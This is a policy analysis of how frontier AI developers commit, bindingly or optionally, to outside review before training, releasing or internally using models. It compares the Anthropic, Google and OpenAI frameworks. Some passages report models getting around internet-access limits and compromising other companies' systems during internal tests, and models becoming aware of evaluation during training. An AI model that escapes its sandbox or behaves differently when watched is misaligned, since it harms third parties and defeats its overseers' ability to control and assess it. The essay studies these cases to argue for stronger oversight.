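# Binding and optional commitments to outside input on frontier AI development, release and internal use

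## What outside input is and which decisions it could reach

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They largely decide for themselves which models to train, release and use internally. Outside input is information, advice, review or approval that they receive before or during such a decision from people they neither employ nor control. Should developers promise to seek this input before acting, or remain free to decide whether to seek it?

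A developer makes a binding commitment when it promises to seek outside input whenever a named condition arises, leaving itself no discretion to skip it. It makes an optional commitment when it says it may seek outside input if it judges this appropriate. A binding commitment can rest on the company's word alone rather than on law, which makes it easier to break but no vaguer. A developer can also bind itself for some decisions and not others, for example by promising to seek input on releases while keeping discretion over what its own staff use.

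### Training, release and internal use

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, separates the decisions. Signatories first judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. They then decide whether to continue development, whether to put the model on the market and whether to use it, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI explains in *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

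Outsiders have had the least involvement in decisions to start or continue training, and there is a technical reason to involve them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that scheming-related behaviour (a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal) can grow during training and then become undetectable in tests of the finished model. They cite measurements of OpenAI's o3 showing that the rate at which the model voiced awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stretch of training. An evaluator who sees only the final version cannot observe such a change.

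Release means making the model available to customers or the public. Most outside testing has concentrated on this stage. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the usual cycle as testing, fixes, more testing and then a decision. Release is also public. Users report faults, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it, so even outsiders the developer never consulted know that a decision was made and can ask who advised on it.

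*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal use, which it calls internal deployment, as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system does real work, often with fewer restrictions than customers would face. Staff may run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model write experimental code or launch training runs. Internal use has no launch date, and there are no customers to notice a change. Developers can continuously retrain a system and connect it to new tools, so even a well-meaning company may struggle to say when it made a decision. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols to the regulator before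 testing begins.

The gap matters more because internal models are probably more capable than public ones. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be released. Charnock and colleagues add that where a planned public release triggers outside review, models meant only for internal use can miss that review altogether. When the public does learn about internal models, it may be because something went wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under internal test got around limits on their internet access and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

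### How far outsiders can be involved

"Involving" outsiders can mean four quite different things.

The weakest form of outside input is to inform outsiders. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, works partly this way. According to Kwon and Casper, companies file confidential risk summaries without the underlying test data, and nobody independent verifies the summaries. Stix and colleagues propose giving selected staff and government agencies a fuller account, describing a model's capabilities and safeguards, before internal use begins. The recipients would know more, but nobody would have to ask for their views.

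Consultation adds the asking. A duty to consult obliges the developer to seek advice and consider it, but not to follow it.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four degrees of disclosure for a review: silence, a statement that it took place, a summary, and a detailed report with its evidence. How much readers learn also depends on the redaction right, the developer's right to have material removed before publication. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, could publish its 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* without the approval of the four developers that had given it non-public information. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face incident, the terms let OpenAI remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

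An approval right is the power to stop a decision by withholding consent. Federal meat inspectors in the United States have something close to this power, since a plant may not slaughter animals for human food unless an inspector is present.

These are not successive levels that each include the ones below. An evaluator can publish a damning review a month after release without having influenced the release. A government agency's private advice may have changed the decision completely, and the public would have no way of knowing.

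### Who the outsiders can be

Third-party evaluators, meaning organisations separate from the developer that test its models or review its safety practices, are the obvious candidates to provide outside input. They bring specialised knowledge and think of tests that the developer's staff did not. But they depend on the developer for access, and NPR reported that they face a lopsided balance of power and potential conflicts of interest.

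Academics may have fewer commercial ties, but they need access just as much. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. It also finds that people from the Global South are consistently scarce among evaluators. That matters for affected groups, the people who would live with the consequences of a decision. They contribute something different from evaluators. Tests can establish whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but they can't settle whether the benefits of releasing it justify the remaining risk, and technical skill gives nobody special authority to decide that.

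Governments can provide outside input through testing institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI argues that independent evaluators, whether governments or other third parties, gain legitimacy from having no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to look for. Developers that pick their own advisers also tend to decide which questions those advisers consider.

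### What makes a promise binding

For outsiders to hold a developer to a promise to seek input, the promise must state what triggers the consultation, who will be consulted or how they will be chosen, that they will be consulted before the decision, what evidence they will see, that the developer must respond to their advice, and what happens if it breaks the promise. The sentence "we may consult external experts where appropriate" states none of these. An observer can't check whether a developer has complied, because even one that consults nobody may have found no occasion appropriate.

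Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises that tie a duty to a triggering condition. Once a model shows a specified dangerous ability, the developer must have matching safeguards ready or delay. A commitment to consult can take the same form, as in "When a model reaches a capability threshold in our safety framework, we will consult external experts." A safety framework is the developer's published policy on severe risks, and a capability threshold is a level of ability at which that policy calls for extra assessment or safeguards. An observer can compare published test results with the threshold and ask whether a consultation followed. But many triggers are visible only inside the company, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge about their own proposals. Adding "and in any case every three months" helps because outsiders can then tell when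 a consultation is due.

A developer that promises to consult "external experts" could still keep that promise by consulting one friendly professor. To be more specific, it can name organisations or adopt a standard. OpenAI named organisations in November 2026, when it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire and described what each would examine, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The open letter in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, offers a standard. It requires that evaluators not be owned or governed by a frontier developer, have no other significant business with it and accept no payment that depends on their findings. A developer could then promise to "consult at least two evaluators who meet the Forum's conditions". Observers can look up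 the evaluators' ownership and funding, and ask them whether the developer consulted them. By contrast, the voluntary document that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 refers only to "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which could describe a great many firms.

The next clause sets the timing, "at least twenty working days before we continue training, release the model or begin to use it internally". Twenty is an arbitrary figure, but any figure lets an observer compare the date on which the evaluators received access with the release date. For internal use, the developer would have to record and disclose a start date, because there is no public launch to mark it. Leaving the timing open would also let the developer choose when to seek a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope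 and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, and Charnock and colleagues suspect that a developer with that choice will be more willing to commission a review when it expects good news.

Even timely consultation can be meaningless if the evaluators see too little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reviews evidence that tests limited to a model's outputs miss risks, and that deeper access raises security worries for developers. The standard in the Forum's letter is the access that a company's own highly privileged employees have. A matching clause would read "we will give them the evidence that our own risk assessors have". An observer cannot verify this directly and has to rely on the evaluators' account of what they saw, so the clause works only if the evaluators are free to give one. The clause also needs detail. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief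 executive, had pledged employee-level access, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the November agreements fell short of it.

The developer then has to respond to the advice. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, with a plan, and to explain why they reject any important ones. To apply this duty before a decision, a developer would commit to publishing the advice and its reply to each recommendation before going ahead. Anyone could then compare the two and see whether a reply was thin or evasive.

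The last part of the commitment states the consequence of a lapse: "If we miss any of these steps, we will stop until we have completed it, and we will report the lapse publicly and to our board." Observers can check whether the developer stopped and reported, at least where the evaluators or an employee can reveal the lapse. If the commitment is voluntary, the main penalty for breaking it is damage to the company's reputation. A legislature that wrote the same steps into law could enforce them with a fine or a court order.

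Even with all these additions, the developer has committed only to consulting. It may read the advice, publish a reply, reject every recommendation and release the model the next day.

### The Seoul commitments

The common starting point for company promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The first sixteen signatories, listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

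In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Companies should define these thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". They should also consider the results of external evaluations and share with trusted actors the more detailed information that they cannot publish, in both cases "as appropriate". They will explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

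The drafters defined "home governments" (the government of the country where the company has its headquarters) but not "trusted actors", so each company decides whom it trusts. It is also unclear whether "as appropriate" in the clause on thresholds qualifies all of the input or only the part from governments. On either reading, the input concerns where to set the thresholds. No clause requires a company to consult anyone when a particular model approaches a threshold, sets a deadline for outside input, or obliges the company to respond to it. The clause on explaining outside involvement is the easiest of the four to check, since an observer can see whether an explanation exists, but a company could have satisfied it by stating that outsiders were not involved at all.

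It is also uncertain whether the text covers internal use. Signatories refer to developing and deploying models, but the text does not define "deploy". Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release. Their finding supports reading "deploy" to include internal use, but does not require it.

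One promise in the text is worded much more firmly. In the extreme, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. But the companies themselves assess whether the risks stay below those thresholds. An outside opinion would matter most in that assessment, and the signatories left it to their own discretion whether to seek one.

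Current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind objected almost at once. In an open letter dated 4 June 2024, quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), they wrote that companies had "only weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks with governments, "and none with civil society". Anthropic and Google DeepMind still attach the qualifier "as appropriate" to external evaluation in their 2026 policies.

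## What developers' safety policies promise today

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all signed at Seoul, have since rewritten their safety frameworks. All three companies describe ways outsiders might advise them, but none promises to consult an outsider before every release of a frontier model or before continuing a training run.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, published on 17 April. OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of which dates from April 2025, contains the company's own rules for severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the latter on 28 May, it described the Preparedness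 Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The table lists each document's provisions on outside input for the three decisions. The Risk Reports in the first row are Anthropic's published assessments of the risks from its models and of its reasons for accepting them.

| Framework | Continuing training | Release | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No duty to consult first. Risk Reports discuss whether to continue development; outsiders must review a report in one narrow case or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. | No duty to consult first. Anthropic "usually" seeks outside feedback on Risk Reports, but does not publish one with each release. | The same review, for internal models that Anthropic judges significantly riskier than those it has already reported on. |
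| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | "May engage" outside actors "where appropriate"; outside experts "as needed" when a model nears a threshold. | The same wording, plus compulsory approval by an internal body once a model reaches a threshold. | The same wording, plus compulsory internal approval for some "high-risk" uses. |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI may test a version during development, and deeper tests "may include" outside evaluators. | Outside testing if OpenAI deems it warranted and suitable testers are available. | The same conditions, for internal agents that substantially advance the capability frontier. |
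| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Experts inform the case for continuing "as available and appropriate". | "May solicit" expert input. | The same wording, but the document covers internal use only "in some cases". |

### Google

The broadest clause on outsiders in Google's framework reads: "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors, including governments". The aim is to inform how the company develops and deploys its models. "Where appropriate" lets Google judge when to consult outsiders. If the clause used "will", Google would have to consult them whenever it judged that appropriate, but "may" lets it decline even then.

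Another clause comes closer to an actual decision. Google's capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, include giving enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google "will assess" how near the model is to the level and analyse the risk, "involving internal and external experts as needed". Google must therefore make the assessment, but it can rely on its own staff alone if it sees no need for outside experts. It gives no test of need that an observer could apply, such as a lack of in-house knowledge about pathogens. In the April version, Google used the same phrase for a new, lower tier of thresholds, which mark significant but not severe risks.

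Google is much firmer about internal approval. Once a model reaches a threshold, Google deploys it externally only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. For thresholds concerning a model's ability to do AI research or escape human control, the same rule applies to high-risk internal use, which Google defines as staff use that could enable severe threats, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating machine-learning research.

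Internal use has no launch date, but Google evidently thinks it can identify a point before certain internal uses begin at which someone has to approve them. It could require an outside opinion at that point, but it has chosen an internal body instead. For models that could help with weapons or hacking, Google requires the approval only before external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop misuse by its own staff. It never makes the approval a condition of further training, although it does require adequate security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

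Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments if it assesses that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and if sharing would make frontier AI safer. It might then disclose the model's characteristics, the test results and its plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. In the ordinary case, a model reaches a dangerous level, Google adds safeguards, and an internal body finds them sufficient before the company releases the model. The clause then doesn't apply, because Google no longer judges the risk to be unmitigated. Where the clause does apply, Google would inform officials of the danger but would not have to ask what they think should happen next.

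### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI describes several points at which outsiders could contribute, and it controls access to each.

If OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, for example because of its own automated test results, it "will" work with third parties to test the model's dangerous abilities independently, "when available and feasible". It applies similar conditions to stress tests, in which outsiders try to defeat a model's safeguards. OpenAI "may" seek stress tests in particular for models above its High threshold, meaning models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. It therefore has no obligation to bring in outsiders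 even when it finds that a model has passed that threshold.

The condition for each "we will" is OpenAI's own conclusion that outside testing is warranted, so the if-then wording comes close to saying that OpenAI will consult outsiders if it decides to. An observer could check the promise if the condition were instead that a model had passed the High threshold.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also "may opt" to obtain independent expert opinions, but OpenAI does not promise that it will. If the group does obtain them, OpenAI promises that they will form part of the analysis the group considers when it assesses a deployment.

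OpenAI's safety policy makes its firmest statement about governments when it discusses nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI does not yet formally track but lists among areas for further research. If a model could meaningfully help somebody develop such a weapon undetected, the listed response is to heighten safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors". OpenAI does not qualify this with "may" or "where appropriate", but it does head the column "Potential response". It explains that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the risk without officials. It offers the government no comparable role for biological and cyber risks, where it can hire specialists and run its own tests.

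Even in the document it wrote to satisfy legislation, OpenAI keeps outside input optional, writing that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". It expands the list of governments whose feedback it might use, from the United States and its partners to the European Commission and other agencies, but again only "where appropriate". Coverage of internal use is limited. The processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI describes the document as the public summary of a fuller framework for the EU, so the unpublished version might be more specific, and the law might require more than either.

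#### The rewrite since August

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its newest model, Astra, neared the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI rated the model as Critical and linked to its announcement of the 2025 version. It does not appear to have published a replacement since.

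OpenAI has published pieces of what a replacement might contain, and they concern training more than the old text did. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence about how the models behave. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of this kind, and that it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

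By November the company had also divided a model's life into three stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them as research, where staff train and test the model in isolated environments; internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, both of which are part of its own governance.

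These changes would make a duty to consult easier to write, because a safety case and a stage review would together give a reviewer something to examine and a deadline for examining it, even for training and internal use. It is still undecided whether the new framework will include outsiders in those reviews. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements with four evaluators, but these do not determine what the framework will require.

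### Anthropic's external review, step by step

Of the three companies, Anthropic has written the most detailed procedure for outside review. The procedure includes real duties and separates the review from the decision to release or use a model.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models, and any internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks, through misalignment or automated research, than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes internal models that do large-scale research fully autonomously. Anthropic's specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The company "will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties with relevant expertise". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then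 decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

The two executives receive whatever informal feedback is available before they decide, so it can still inform the decision. But Anthropic says only that it "usually" seeks this feedback, which is not a commitment, and it does not promise to name the people it asked or publish what they said. The formal review in section 3.6 is a separate process. Anthropic calls it an experiment because, it says, there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this sort of work.

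#### What triggers it

Anthropic must complete a formal review when a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model and has a "significantly redacted" public version.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates to about twice its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research. A model that could help design a novel biological weapon but fell short on research would not meet the condition.

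Anthropic itself has found this threshold hard to define. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that progress at a constant rate would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI tools. In February, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a related research threshold in the older policy, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. An outsider would therefore struggle to show that Anthropic had failed to recognise when the threshold was crossed.

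A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust makes that judgement, and the wording suggests that any one of them can make it alone. At least 200 employees see the full report and could object if they think too much was redacted.

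The second condition makes sense if the purpose of review is transparency, since anyone can criticise an argument published in full, and a reviewer is needed to read it for the public only when parts are withheld. It makes less sense if the purpose is advice. A company deciding whether to use a model capable of automating AI research might badly need a second opinion, but publishing its full report would exempt the report from compulsory review.

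In its summary of plans for automated research, Anthropic writes that it will publish Risk Reports "subject to external review by at least one" qualified party, without mentioning redactions. According to a footnote, the summary adds no separate commitments, so the narrower rule in section 3.6 appears to apply.

#### Who reviews, and what they see

Anthropic requires reviewers to have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can give misleading results. Reviewers must also have incentives to be candid, which excludes, for example, a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors also can't have family or romantic ties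 to anyone at the company, or live with them.

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult its Board and get the Trust's approval. It may redact the Risk Report it gives them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because a passage is sensitive. Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as each section goes to at least one of them.

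Reviewers get generous access to the document, and Anthropic expects to spend "some time" on their follow-up questions, but it does not promise them access to the models, the raw test results or the staff who ran the tests. They can point out gaps in the reasoning or insufficient evidence, but they may be unable to tell if a reported result is wrong.

#### What becomes public

The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is rigorous. They also identify where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They judge the redactions too, including whether any redacted passage is material to their disagreements. Anthropic will ask them to publish their findings in a written report. They must protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture or size, but Anthropic places no other restrictions on what they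 publish, including complaints about its own conduct. This gives the reviewers more freedom than arrangements that let a developer remove anything non-public.

Anthropic does not commit to responding to the recommendations. It could publish a review with ten recommendations, adopt none of them and give no reasons without breaching section 3.6.

#### When the review happens

At Anthropic, formal review usually starts after executives have approved the Risk Report. They then "promptly" share the report with the Board and the Trust. The reviewers receive it within one week of that submission, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will "try to work toward" completing the review before the Board and the Trust consider the report, and "may require this later".

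The gap can be even wider for a new model. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 January and, on 10 January, starts using an internal model that crosses the automated-research threshold. The company must publish its own analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. But the external review requirement applies to Risk Reports, and the next one may not be due until 1 July. If the executives send a heavily redacted report to the Board that day, the reviewers must have it by 8 July, and Anthropic will ask them to comment by 7 August. By then, staff could have used the model for almost seven months. Even with a report every three months, the wait would be about four months.

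A late review can still be useful because Anthropic keeps making decisions about a model after first deploying it. A critical review could lead the company to add safeguards or change its plans for the next model. Anthropic must also discuss in its next Risk Report whether internal deployments made between reports still look reasonable in light of new information. But section 3.6 guarantees outside advice only for those later decisions.

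### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees, established under Anthropic's own corporate structure, who elect some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's summary, version 3.2 of the policy, in force since 29 April 2026, gave the Trust a new power to request external review of Risk Reports and newly required its approval for the choice of reviewers. It also formalised a requirement that the company brief the Trust regularly.

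The Trust's power to request a review allows for reviews in many more cases than the original trigger covers. If the Trust asks, Anthropic "will conduct" a review of a report or of particular sections, whether or not a model is highly capable and whether or not the public version omits anything important. This is a binding commitment with an unusual condition, because the request comes from someone other than the executive whose decision is under examination. However, Anthropic may make such a review private, so the public might never learn the result. And because the power covers Risk Reports, the policy gives the Trust no explicit right to demand a review of a new model before its launch.

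The Trust has its own approval right in one situation. If Anthropic concludes that risks across the industry are high, but a major reason for its decision to go ahead is that its own models add relatively little to them, both the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Neither has to wait for the external reviewers to finish.

Whether the Trust counts as an outsider is debatable. Its members don't answer to the chief executive as employees do, but the Trust is part of the company's governance and depends on the company for information. Its new powers are probably most useful for bringing in people who are more clearly independent.

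### What happened to the earlier promise

Anthropic made a simpler promise in an earlier version of the policy, version 2.0 from October 2024, which added external expert input on its capability and safeguard assessments to what it called its procedural commitments. Those assessments directly affected whether Anthropic could train or deploy a model, because it had also promised not to do either without adequate safeguards.

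Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. The new version is organised around Risk Reports. It turns the company's more ambitious safety standards into recommendations for the whole industry, and some of its promises depend on what competitors do. The formal review of the reports is more demanding than a request for expert input, with rules on independence, almost complete access to the report and a public result. But Anthropic has to hold this review much less often, and it now says it will "usually" seek ordinary expert input before an executive decision. For anyone who wants outsiders to have a say before a particular model goes ahead, this looks like a weaker promise than the old one, even though the review procedure is better.

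Anthropic has kept one regular duty that doesn't depend on a capability threshold. About once a year, it will commission a third party to check only whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could report that Anthropic skipped a required external review or chose its reviewers improperly, but would not judge whether the company was right to release a model.

### How long the wording lasts, and how it scores

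A company can also change its framework, so even a firmly worded commitment binds it only until the next revision, unless a law or contract requires the company to keep it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust but does not need its consent. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect. It issued four revisions between April and July 2026, one of which strengthened external review. Anthropic could use the same procedure to weaken external review without telling the public in advance. Google reviews its framework at least once a year and expects it to "evolve substantially". OpenAI allows itself 30 days to publish material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework and its reasons for them.

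SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of a wider group of 12 companies against 65 criteria and gave them between 8% and 35%. The criteria cover risk management as a whole, so a low total doesn't by itself show that a company neglects outside input. SaferAI also scored documents rather than conduct, so a developer that consults several institutes before every launch but writes only that it "may" do so can score worse on its wording than one that writes "will" and consults nobody.

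## The case for binding developers to consult outsiders

A company that launches a model early gets the revenue and a lead over its rivals. If the model then helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. The company may lose customers or a lawsuit, but its losses will probably be much smaller than everyone else's combined. The company also judges whether the launch is safe enough, using test results that nobody outside has seen.

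People who want binding commitments start from the fact that developers decide when their own systems are too risky to release or scale while also pursuing capability, speed and market position. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which 48 authors published in January 2026, calls this a "structural conflict of interest". The argument doesn't assume that developers are dishonest. Safety teams can come under pressure to test less or sign off early to keep a launch date. Even without such pressure, members of a close team tend to keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. The people who live with the results "have little ability to scrutinize or contest" them.

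It is harder to establish how far the conflict distorts real decisions. ITPro reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but that allegation is not a finding. Aviation offers a firmer precedent. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case where regulators left too much certification to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

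These arguments don't show that consultation should be compulsory, because a developer aware of its own bias could ask for advice voluntarily, as several do. The case for a binding commitment is that a developer free to skip consultation would be most likely to do so just before a launch, when a delay would hurt most, even though the most useful advice may be advice that would cause a delay.

### Why a sincere plan to consult can fail

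A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose an outside review costs the developer 2, mostly in staff time and delay. There is a 5% chance that the model has a serious fault, which the review would catch in time. An uncaught fault does harm worth 200, of which the developer bears 20 and other people bear 180.

Just before the launch, the review would save the developer 5% of 20, or 1, but cost it 2, so the developer skips it to avoid a net loss of 1. For society as a whole, including the developer, the review would save 5% of 200, or 10, at the same cost of 2, so skipping it forgoes a net gain of 8.

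With these costs, the developer would choose a review only if it thought the chance of a fault was above 10%, whereas society would want one above 1%. If a rival's approaching launch makes delay more expensive and raises the cost of the review to 4, these thresholds double to 20% and 2%. Outsiders can't tell where a given model falls relative to these thresholds, because only the developer has the evidence. A company that skips a review at a 0.5% risk and one that skips it at 9% can both say that a review wasn't appropriate.

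A few months earlier, the developer wants customers, investors and officials to trust it. Suppose that a promise of outside review, if they believe it, earns the developer 1.5 in trust, perhaps because customers sign contracts sooner. Promising and then holding the review is worth 2.5 to the developer (1.5 in trust and 1 in avoided harm) at a cost of 2, so it should promise.

By launch day, however, the developer has already collected the 1.5. Only the old comparison of 1 against 2 remains, so it now does better by breaking its word. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan at the outset is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. This can happen even if the developer didn't lie and hasn't changed its mind about the risk.

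Outsiders can foresee this, so they have little reason to reward a statement that the company "may" consult experts "where appropriate". They can guess that on launch day the company will decide consultation isn't appropriate. A developer that keeps its discretion therefore loses trust it could have earned. On these numbers, it would be better off if it could bind itself to consult.

To do so, it must stand to lose more by breaking the promise than the 1 it would save. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly defines a commitment as an actor binding itself so that going back would be impossible or would leave it significantly worse off. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. This definition requires more than firm wording on a company's website, but a fine, a contract or a loss of reputation worth slightly more than 1 would be enough to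 secure a review that saves society 10.

The table shows how the result changes if outsiders don't believe the promise or if the review catches only half the faults. The last column leaves out any value society places on trust.

| Case | Value to the developer of promising and reviewing | Cost | Net for the developer | Saved by breaking the promise at launch | Net for society if the review happens |
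|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders believe the promise; review catches every fault | 2.5 | 2 | +0.5 | 1 | +8 |
| Outsiders disbelieve it; review catches every fault | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | +8 |
| Outsiders believe it; review catches half the faults | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | +3 |
| Outsiders disbelieve it; review catches half the faults | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | +3 |

If outsiders don't believe a developer's promise to consult them, the developer has no reason to make it, even though the review would benefit everyone else just as much. If the trust a developer earns rises in proportion to the share of outsiders who believe the promise, at least two-thirds of them must believe it before the developer gains from making the promise. This hurts a company that would have kept its word, because nobody can distinguish it from one that wouldn't.

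Outsiders have reason to doubt AI companies' safety commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that the companies design these commitments themselves, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them unilaterally. When Anthropic changed its safety policy in May 2025, no external body could demand a justification or impose consequences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, concluding that companies "cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement mechanisms". Taken literally, that seems too strong, because a company with enough reputation to lose could make a credible promise without a regulator, provided outsiders would notice if it broke its word.

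If the review catches only half the faults, society still gains, but the developer only breaks even. The developer probably does worse than that, because outsiders who know the review is weak will give it less trust in return. A catch rate well below 100% is realistic. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

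By the same arithmetic, not every decision is worth reviewing. If the chance of a fault is 0.5%, a review that catches every fault saves society 1 on average and costs 2. A binding commitment therefore needs a trigger, such as a capability threshold, that picks out the decisions where a serious fault is reasonably likely.

### Why internal use needs the promise most

Customers' trust was worth 1.5 to the developer in the example, but a model used only inside the company has no customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not prioritise external release, which leaves no business customer to insist on an audit. California's SB 53 requires developers to send officials risk summaries, but by default only every three months, so a summary may arrive well after staff have started using the model.

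Internal use can still harm people outside the company. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Charnock and colleagues describe three incidents disclosed by Anthropic, in which models in cybersecurity tests reached the internet through misconfigured test environments. The models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' live systems, and Anthropic initially failed to notice. One of Meta's models compromised another company's systems in a similar way. The affected organisations had no say in whether those tests went ahead.

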